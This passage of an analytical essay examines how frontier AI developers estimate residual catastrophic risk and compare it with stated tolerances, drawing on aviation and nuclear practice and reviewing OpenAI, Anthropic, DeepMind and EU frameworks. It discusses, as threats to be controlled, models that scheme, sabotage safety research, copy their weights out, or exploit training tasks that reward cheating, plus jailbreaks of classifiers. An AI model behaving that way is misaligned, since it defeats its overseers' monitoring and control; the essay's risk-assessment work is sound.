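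The method also lowers the total when one vague claim is split into four precise ones, because the split adds three more places for doubt, even though it improves the argument. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers more useful for deciding what to work on. In their example, removing one doubt about detecting attacks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing one about shutting off the model would raise it only to 20%.

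If a developer is 95% confident that the risk is acceptable, the other 5% is the chance that the argument fails. The developer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe separately.

### What testing alone cannot show

Measuring residual risk would be better than asking experts about it, but very low rates can't be measured in practice. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues calculate is 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Similar requirements for software led Littlewood and Strigini to argue, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), that testing alone cannot establish such rates.

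The rule of three implies that testers need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand computers running day and night would take about 340 years to log that many. Less demanding standards of proof do not help much. A tester who begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures.

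Engineers still accept this limit. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) found that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a system went into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard also recognizes how hard it is to show such reliability through statistical testing.

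The hypothetical residual risk of 0.0021 severe events a year is a far less ambitious claim, but confirming it by observation would still take about 1,400 years without a severe event, and developers replace their models within months.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of tests at once. They can also test each control separately, and showing that one control fails about one time in ten takes only dozens or hundreds of trials. But combining three such rates into an overall failure rate of one in 1,000 still depends on arguing that the controls fail independently, unless testers attack all three together.

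### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Since an argument has to fill the space that tests leave, the argument's own reliability becomes part of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

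In the invented example, let there be a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong, and suppose that the controls would then fail half the time. Without controls, the event would occur 0.2 times a year:

- Analysis right: 0.95 × 0.0021 = about 0.0020 a year
- Analysis wrong: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0050 a year
- Total: about 0.0070 a year, or once in about 140 years

Most of the risk now comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If the developer made the controls perfect whenever the analysis is right, the total would fall only to 0.0050. Halving the chance of error instead would lower it to about 0.0046.

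Both new inputs are guesses, so it is worth varying them:

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Controls then fail 10% of the time | Controls then fail 50% of the time | Controls then always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0023 a year | 0.0031 | 0.0041 |
| 5% | 0.0030 | 0.0070 | 0.0120 |
| 20% | 0.0057 | 0.0217 | 0.0417 |

Even this table keeps the frequency without controls at 0.2, and the analyst may have got that wrong too.

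Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and retraction catches only some flaws. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Errors also accumulate over a long argument. A safety argument for one particle collider had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument.

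The 5% figure looks optimistic for AI safety cases, which lack the kind of well-tested theories that physicists had. Anthropic revised its February 2026 rating within months, after finding a route to its models that the analysis had left out. Chambers and colleagues found unsupported claims of independence in many of the fuel depot analyses they reviewed.

The objection that an error could just as well mean a lower true risk holds for moderate estimates, but a very low estimate has little room to fall. If the controls in the example turned out to be perfect whenever the analysis was wrong, the total would drop by only 0.0001 a year. A second objection is that the correction might be mistaken too, and so need correcting in turn, without end. Ord and colleagues accept this but calculate that it makes limited difference. Someone who gives their reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should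 still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

A second argument can help if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments. Such black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and if they could lose it, the black holes that cosmic rays create would already have destroyed dense stars. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds a second argument for the controls, with an independent 20% chance of being flawed. The chance that both arguments are flawed is 1%, and the total falls from 0.0070 to 0.0031 a year.

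### The case for numbers and the case against

People who favor numbers point out that anyone who releases a model or continues to train it is implicitly judging the risk to be low enough, whether or not they write that judgment down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and such decisions normally rely on rough, contested probabilities.

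Numbers also help analysts find where people disagree. The two groups in the malware study could both have called the help from AI "significant," but their figures, 38% and 70–75%, led the analysts to see that the groups disagreed about whether capture-the-flag puzzles resemble criminal work, which researchers can investigate. Numbers also make errors easier to notice. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and insurers see no change, the analysts know they have something to fix.

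One objection to quantifying residual risk is that a figure such as 0.0021 looks like a measurement. An executive may remember the number and forget that somebody guessed one of its inputs, the share of failures with a common cause. The figure's author can also bring the total under a limit by changing several inputs slightly, without any one change looking unreasonable.

A deeper problem is that nobody can check estimates of catastrophe against a record of catastrophes, whereas weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. The science also lacks a stable consensus, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute to the pace of technological change. As a partial way to check the estimates, Ord and colleagues propose using the same model to predict smaller, more common events. A developer could forecast how many jailbreaks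 outsiders will report next quarter, or how many test environments will turn out to have internet access, and compare the forecasts with what happens. Good forecasts of minor failures would not prove that the estimate for a catastrophe is right, but bad ones would be a strong reason to distrust it.

Adversaries make residual risk harder to estimate because they look for whatever the analysis left out, and a scheming model could do the same. A failure rate measured in March may describe attacks that nobody uses by June. This is a reason to put an expiry date on each estimate, whether it is given in numbers or words, and to weight the chance of error heavily.

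Estimates of residual risk seem most trustworthy for comparing options within one analysis, while the absolute level of risk is much less certain. Rough inputs can be quite useful to a developer deciding between adding a fourth control and checking for gaps in coverage, because many of the errors affect both options alike.

### Whether companies will produce high-assurance cases

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will argue convincingly, when the stakes are highest, that the risk is very low. Greenblatt suggests a rough standard of at most 0.25% total existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) over a company's lifetime. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, Greenblatt puts the chance that they will meet such a standard below 20%.

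The difficulty is partly security, because the company would have to protect the weights against the most capable governments, and partly scheming. Greenblatt thinks that even if the evidence about a model's goals turned out unusually well, there would still be about a 3% chance that it was scheming. Getting from 3% to 0.25% requires a further reduction by a factor of about 12, which monitoring and containment might provide. But Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive. Greenblatt also doesn't expect a company to stop if it can't make the case, because its rivals would carry on.

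Joshua Clymer, lead author of two of the safety case papers discussed earlier, is more hopeful about preventing misuse. Clymer thinks companies could already give high assurance against some catastrophic misuse, because skilled testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards and the company can monitor the black market for jailbreaks. The eleven months in which contractors used Claude without its biological classifiers are evidence against this view.

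Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than it first appears about AI far more capable than people. Clymer doesn't expect high assurance for at least five years either, but thinks careful developers could become more than 90% confident that such a system is safe. A remaining doubt of 10% is 40 times what Greenblatt's standard allows.

They also differ on the effects of writing a safety case. Greenblatt worries that people who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason toward that conclusion, and would prefer open-ended analysis that might produce clear evidence of danger. Clymer has found that writing a safety case exposes problems that tests miss, such as misconduct too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in use. OpenAI requires a written dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which is one way to find such problems with less bias.

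Greenblatt mainly objects to the hope of proving that risk is very low. This objection doesn't weaken the case for estimating risk, and may strengthen it. A developer who can't support an estimate of 0.25% may still have good grounds for reporting 3%, and the people deciding whether to go ahead would want to know that.

### What "very low" leaves out

Many developers avoid putting a number on residual risk by describing it in words. A verbal rating is still an estimate, because someone who calls a risk "very low" has compared it with something. But one reader may take "very low" to mean a chance of one in 1,000 per year and another may take it to mean one in a million, and both can approve the same report.

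The words also usually leave out the time period and the size of the harm, and they can't be added up. Ten scenarios that each occur 0.0021 times a year might all be rated "very low," but together they produce a severe event about once in 47 years. Words don't show how much an estimate has changed, either. When Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low," a reader could not tell whether its estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

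When a risk is described only in words, readers also may not be able to tell whether the author has allowed for being wrong. The black hole analysis concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever," without giving a probability. That may be a fair summary of the physics, but it leaves out how likely the physicists thought it was that all three of their arguments had failed.

Verbal ratings have some merit when the evidence supports only a ranking. An analyst who knows little more than that one risk is larger than another would mislead people by writing 0.0021. The simplest improvement is to define the words. A developer could state that "very low" means less than one chance in 1,000 per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, including the chance that the analysis is mistaken. Reviewers could then dispute the rating and compare it with a numerical tolerance.

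A range is more informative than a single number, as long as it includes any small chance of something much worse. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a severe event would happen 0.001 times a year, and a 10% chance that the controls are badly flawed and it would happen 0.1 times a year. The most likely value is 0.001, but the average is about 0.011, eleven times as high. The human experts in the ransomware study gave similarly skewed answers, with the average above the middle half of the range. A developer who reports only a best guess, or a range that covers only the most likely outcomes, will leave out most of the expected harm.

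Another approach is to set a conservative bound by choosing a pessimistic value wherever the evidence is thin. In the invented example, crediting only one of the three controls gives 0.02 severe events a year. If that rate is acceptable, the analyst doesn't need to work out how often the controls fail together. If it isn't, the bound doesn't show whether the system is dangerous or the analyst was merely cautious, and combining several pessimistic values can make almost any system look unacceptable. A bound can also be too low. Crediting one control allows for a common cause disabling the other two, but the true rate could still exceed the bound if the credited control was switched off or an attacker finds a route the analyst never considered.

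## Comparing residual risk with a stated tolerance

Deciding whether to release a model requires both an estimate of residual risk and a *risk tolerance*, the level of residual risk the decision-maker will accept. It is better to choose the tolerance before seeing the estimate. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power publish tolerances as numbers. AI developers choose their own, and mostly express them as descriptions of what a model can do or as words such as "acceptable."

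### Tolerances in other industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two limits for the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular person. For a member of the public, a chance above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and a chance below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is one in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which reviews how several industries set such limits, reports that the British nuclear industry uses the same two figures for the public.

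Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable," or ALARP. The rule grew out of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An operator may stop reducing the risk only when the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a severe event would cost $10 billion, and a new control would lower its frequency by 0.0001 a year, preventing $1 million of expected harm annually. The operator could hardly refuse the control at $1.5 million a year, but could probably refuse it at $100 million. Critics find the rule vague, and some think it discourages innovation.

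To show compliance, a British nuclear operator submits a safety case to the regulator, which can challenge both the risk estimate and the reasons for rejecting further measures. In a criminal prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic aircraft failures to one in a billion flight hours. Because testing cannot establish a rate that low, manufacturers rely on analysis. They work out which combinations of faults could bring the aircraft down, estimate how often each would occur, and give the results to the regulator before it certifies the design. The limit is per flight hour, so a fleet that flies ten million hours a year could meet it and still have one such failure a century on average. An AI developer should likewise say whether its tolerance applies to one model, to the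 whole company or to the industry.

Limits on individual risk work better for a factory than for an AI catastrophe. If 60 million people each faced a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about 60 would die in an average year. An individual limit doesn't distinguish between 60 separate deaths a year and one disaster every thousand years that kills 60,000. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for events that kill large numbers of people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities regarded one in a million as acceptable and one in 10,000 as unacceptable.

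### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues call a tolerance of this kind a *risk threshold*. It limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by capping how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is easier to apply because developers can more reliably test what a model does than estimate how much harm will follow.

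A capability threshold specifies when a developer must add controls, but not how well those controls must work. Suppose a developer requires strong safeguards for any model that can break into hardened networks. The model in the invented example can do this, so the developer adds three controls and estimates a residual risk of 0.0021 severe events a year. The rule sets no maximum frequency, so nobody can determine whether this estimate satisfies it. Developers with residual risks of 0.0002 and 0.02 could also claim to comply.

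Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to choose the capability threshold. The developer first sets the tolerance, then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without controls, and for controls that would bring the risk back down. If the tolerance is 0.001 severe events a year, controls would become necessary once an uncontrolled model could cause more than that. The model in the example would cause 0.2 a year without controls, so they would have to cut the frequency by a factor of 200. Staff could still base routine decisions on capability tests, but a reviewer could ask whether the controls achieve that reduction.

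The tolerance also has to specify which risks it covers and over what period. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer also needs a limit on the total, because the risks from separate scenarios add up. The period matters because a limit on harm within 12 months could leave out a biological weapons project that takes several years.

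A company that commits to a risk limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it estimated is acceptable. But a firm limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no single expert controls the total estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. An estimate above the threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the company publishes the threshold and explains any decision to exceed it.

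### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came fairly close to setting a limit on residual risk. OpenAI planned to rate models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would run the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards and a version with them, to get scores before and after mitigation. It could release a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

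The scores still described a model's abilities. A model that could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon would rate high, while one that gave meaningful help only to experts would rate medium. OpenAI could therefore release a highly capable model if safeguards reduced the help it gave in tests to the medium level. But such a score does not measure how many attackers would get past the safeguards, and those who did would again have a model that rates high. OpenAI described its levels as speculative.

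When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it dropped the low and medium levels, so it could no longer express its release limit as "medium or below." It now had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with High capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It therefore gives numbers for severity but only the word "sufficiently" for likelihood.

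OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs, but others that met new security requirements went ahead. OpenAI writes the Critical standard, so it also controls when a halt can end.

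That month, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly written in 2023. OpenAI wants the new version to combine its training and deployment safeguards. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases in training. The changes it announced in August, such as wider monitoring and faster alerts, would lower the residual risk but set no limit on how much may remain.

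### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels." Anthropic gave no figure for "acceptable," but it presented the standard as one it would meet regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with version 3, which it has since amended four times, most recently with version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect in July.

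Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter industry recommendations only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a very powerful model.

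Under the new policy, each of Anthropic's Risk Reports has to cover the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, the risk its systems add to what other available systems already pose. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it has to add four things:

- a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors
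- an explanation of how that comparison affected its assessment
- an account of the benefits of continuing
- a description of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

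Anthropic could follow all of these rules and still go ahead after finding a high absolute risk, because it has set no limit on that risk. The amendments have not added a limit, but they clarify or revise capability thresholds, change what Anthropic discloses, and give the Trust more power over outside reviews. The policy's most precise figures concern capability. One threshold, for example, is that models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost. For misuse, by contrast, the industry-wide standard is a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes describes Risk Reports as quantifying risk, although the February report gave its overall conclusion on known chemical and biological weapons in words rather than numbers.

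*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI wrote in a personal capacity, gives a mixed assessment of the change. Williams and Freund worry that without its commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections.

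Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the new policy. They prefer an honest account of Anthropic's constraints to a promise it would not keep, and they value the requirement to explain decisions about models that only its staff use. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause. They still object mainly that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Their judgment of the policy's transparency is fair, but the new policy sets no limit on how much residual risk Anthropic will accept, whereas the old one had a limit that it did not define.

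Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still choose to stop. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, said that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. The pause suggests that Williams and Freund's fears about voluntary restraint may have been too strong. But without a published limit, outsiders cannot predict when Anthropic will stop or check whether it should have stopped sooner.

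### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind bases its rules on *critical capability levels*. Its February 2025 framework, since revised, defined these as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in the main foreseeable ways. Once a model reached such a level, a corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. This is stronger than requiring a list of safeguards, because someone has to argue that the safeguards are enough. But unless the company defines "adequate," a reviewer has no stated tolerance to compare the residual risk with.

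The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining tiers of capability, and they may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the controls. The Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

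OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the Code. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce that risk. This has the right form for a decision rule, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing its risk tiers, which mostly describe capabilities. The framework covers harms as small as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, well below the level of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. A risk that OpenAI has sufficiently minimized under one document might therefore need a separate judgment under the other.

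OpenAI applies a safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless the company can rule this out. This helps if testers underestimate the model's capabilities, but it doesn't account for overestimated safeguards. A margin on residual risk would cover both errors. For example, if the tolerance is 0.001 severe events a year and the margin is a factor of ten, the developer's estimate of residual risk would need to be below 0.0001 severe events a year.

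| Rule | Condition for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The score after mitigation is medium or lower | OpenAI's leadership and board |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed limit; Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risk | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major part |
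| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The safety case is adequate | A corporate governance body |
| OpenAI, under the EU Code | Residual risk is within "acceptable" levels, with a safety margin | OpenAI, with advice from its safety group and outside experts |

In each row, the company that wants to release the model also decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas British nuclear operators and American aircraft makers must meet a limit that someone else set.

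### Marginal risk as a standard

Marginal risk measures how much one developer's decision would change the overall risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may prevent little harm. A developer that considers only absolute risk could give up the benefits of a release without making anyone much safer.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, 0.05 severe events a year would occur without AI. Either a developer's new model or a competitor's existing one would alone raise this to 0.15, and both together would raise it to 0.16. The competitor is also planning a stronger model that would raise it to 0.25 whether or not the developer releases anything.

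| Baseline | Risk before release | Risk after release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The competitor's existing model | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| The competitor's planned model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A developer that can choose its baseline after seeing these numbers could pass almost any test. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. They also want limits on marginal risk to be absolute amounts instead of percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

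Even with an agreed baseline, every developer can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk is high. Suppose two companies each sell an unguarded model that attackers could use to cause the same 0.2 severe events a year. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both models would prevent those events.

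Total risk can also grow in small steps. If a rule allows each new model to add up to 0.001 severe events a year to the risk from models already on sale, 20 releases can add 0.02 a year without any developer breaking the rule. Comparing each model with a baseline fixed at a past date would show the accumulated increase. Some capability thresholds already use a fixed baseline. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For novel ones, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

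Marginal risk is therefore useful to a single developer choosing between options, but a poor standard for deciding whether the industry is safe enough. That decision requires a limit on total risk and someone with the authority to enforce it on every developer. If a government tolerated 0.001 severe events a year from ten developers combined, it might allow each developer 0.0001. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set such limits. Anthropic also thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers need to make a safety argument and whether each argument is adequate.

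### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all written by March 2025. It finds that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan to estimate it. The essay argues that developers have not shown that they understand the risks well enough to justify continuing. Collman, Rogero and Brewer published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, but the views are their own.

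Collman and colleagues also object that developers list the dangers they can foresee without estimating the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer could justify the omission with evidence that the risk was below some percentage, but not by saying that it was poorly understood. They also add missing words to quotations from the frameworks to show where developers treat their own assessments as facts. For instance, they change a rule for models that "pose" a severe risk into a rule for models that the developer assesses to pose one.

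Collman and colleagues take as their model of good practice an organization such as NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the limits beyond which it would stop. They would want AI developers to provide estimates with the uncertainty stated, so that others could criticize them, even though developers may object that any figure would be a guess.

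Some of the essay is out of date. It claims that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes, but Anthropic later went most of a year without learning of a public universal jailbreak of its biological classifiers. Anthropic's newer policy also requires it to assess absolute risk and weigh it against benefits, as Collman and colleagues had asked. They suspect that an honest accounting would show the risk to be unacceptable, but the lack of numbers does not confirm this. Their central complaint still applies to the later rules from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which states how much residual risk is too much.

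This criticism is compatible with Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A developer can publish a tolerance and a rough estimate, admit that the estimate is poor, and still use capability tests for most decisions. Outsiders could then see which assumptions the decision depended on.

### Comparing the invented example with a tolerance

Suppose the developer in the invented example decides in advance to tolerate at most 0.001 severe events a year, or one every 1,000 years. In this table, the model and its three controls stay the same, and only the assumptions behind the estimate change from row to row.

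| What the estimate allows for | Severe events per year | Compared with the tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three controls that fail independently | 0.0002 | One-fifth | Passes |
| Causes that defeat all three controls | 0.0021 | About 2 times | Fails |
| Shared causes, and no controls on 2% of use | 0.0061 | About 6 times | Fails |
| Shared causes, and a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong | 0.0070 | 7 times | Fails |

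A developer that relied only on the first row would release the model. The last two rows each account for just one problem, either the gap in coverage or the chance of a flawed analysis. Accounting for both gives about 0.0109 severe events a year, nearly 11 times the tolerance.

Working backward from the tolerance shows how much better the evidence would have to be. With full coverage and a sound analysis, shared causes could account for no more than about 4% of each control's failures, compared with 10% in the example. If the controls worked perfectly wherever they ran, the developer could leave at most 0.5% of use uncovered. If a flawed analysis meant that the controls failed half the time, the chance of such a flaw could be no more than 1%, even with no other source of risk. With all three problems present, these limits would have to be lower still.

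The developer may find it easier to reduce the inherent risk. Every part of the estimate is proportional to the frequency without controls, so cutting that frequency from 0.2 to about 0.018 severe events a year would bring the total down from 0.0109 to the tolerance. The developer might achieve this roughly 11-fold reduction by removing the abilities that attackers need most. If that would make the model useless, the developer could keep it in a more restricted setting and write a new safety case for it.

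Even if the estimate passed, the developer might still have to reduce the risk further. If the developer followed the British approach and set a lower limit of 0.00001, the estimate of 0.0002 would fall between the two limits. The developer would then have to keep adding controls until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The tolerance needs as much scrutiny as the estimate. If a severe event means 1,000 deaths, a tolerance of 0.001 a year is ten times the frequency that British authorities considered unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. By that standard, even the estimate of 0.0002 a year is too high. A developer that chose its tolerance after seeing the table could pick 0.01 a year, and all four estimates would pass.

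## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic published two full Risk Reports in 2026, in February and August, and a shorter report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed parts of both full reports, sometimes with access to nonpublic evidence. Anthropic states its overall ratings in words, but the August report contains an explicit formula that readers can check against the evidence.

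### Capabilities first, controls second

The February report covers four catastrophic risks: sabotage by a model working inside a powerful organization, automated research that advances technical fields faster than society can adjust, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. For each risk, Anthropic first describes what its models can do and how they behave, then describes its controls, and then gives a rating. In the sabotage section, Anthropic states that the description of capabilities and behavior leaves aside safeguards and other countermeasures.

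| Risk | What Anthropic reported about its most capable model | Main controls it listed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Heavily used inside the company; no sign of dangerous, consistently pursued goals | Internal monitoring, security, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Far from able to automate research fully | Continued measurement of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
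| Known weapons | High levels of biology and chemistry knowledge | Classifiers and the measures that support them | Very low but not negligible |
| New weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups | Continued measurement of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the second and fourth rows, the listed controls mostly measure the model. A capability test may prompt the company to add a safeguard later, but it doesn't prevent harm today. The residual risk in those rows is therefore nearly the same as the inherent risk, and the ratings depend on inability arguments.

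The sabotage row is harder to interpret. Anthropic supports it with four claims about the model: earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, an alignment assessment found none, the model could not have undermined that assessment, and it had limited ability to reason out of sight or handle long tasks. Anthropic then cites monitoring and security. But the summary rates only the end result, so a reader can't tell how much of the "very low" rating Anthropic attributes to the model rather than the controls. A second rating, for the same model with the monitoring switched off, would have made this clear.

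Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms. For example, if the chance from other causes were 2%, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%, and the sabotage would add half as much expected harm as all other causes combined.

### Attempt and success in the April update

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the risk more sharply. A model has to attempt something harmful, and the attempt has to succeed:

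**risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds despite the controls**

Anthropic assesses the first factor from the model's alignment and the second from its own monitoring and security. It then applies both to each way harm could occur, such as tampering with safety research or copying the model's weights to outside computers.

The division explains how Anthropic could call Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and still rate the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." The model was much more capable than earlier ones, especially at software and cybersecurity, and staff gave it more freedom to work alone. If, for example, better alignment cuts the chance of an attempt by a third while greater ability doubles the chance of success, the risk rises by a third.

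Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for a model of this capability but not for stronger ones. It gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier Claude models because the jump in capability was larger than usual. It had checked its training tasks in advance for ones that rewarded cheating and fixed many of them, but it had not measured how well the check worked and knew that some had got through.

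Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of a red-team exercise on the system that monitors training. The testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system. A reviewer who relied on the first version might have used the result as the failure rate of the entire control.

The scope also changed between February and April, which makes the two ratings harder to compare. In February, sabotage included "innocent mistakes" that a model might make when the stakes were high, but the April report excludes honest mistakes. It also covers six routes to harm instead of eight, because Mythos Preview had only a limited release and Anthropic left out harm through outside customers. In February, Anthropic believed that serious harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with little human oversight, whereas in April it said only that the likelihood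 "would be higher." None of these changes is unreasonable, but each tends to lower the rating without making the model safer.

### The formula in the August report

The August report describes the situation as of July 15, 2026. Its misalignment section focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that staff use both heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous work. A safety case that began at public release would not cover Model 2.

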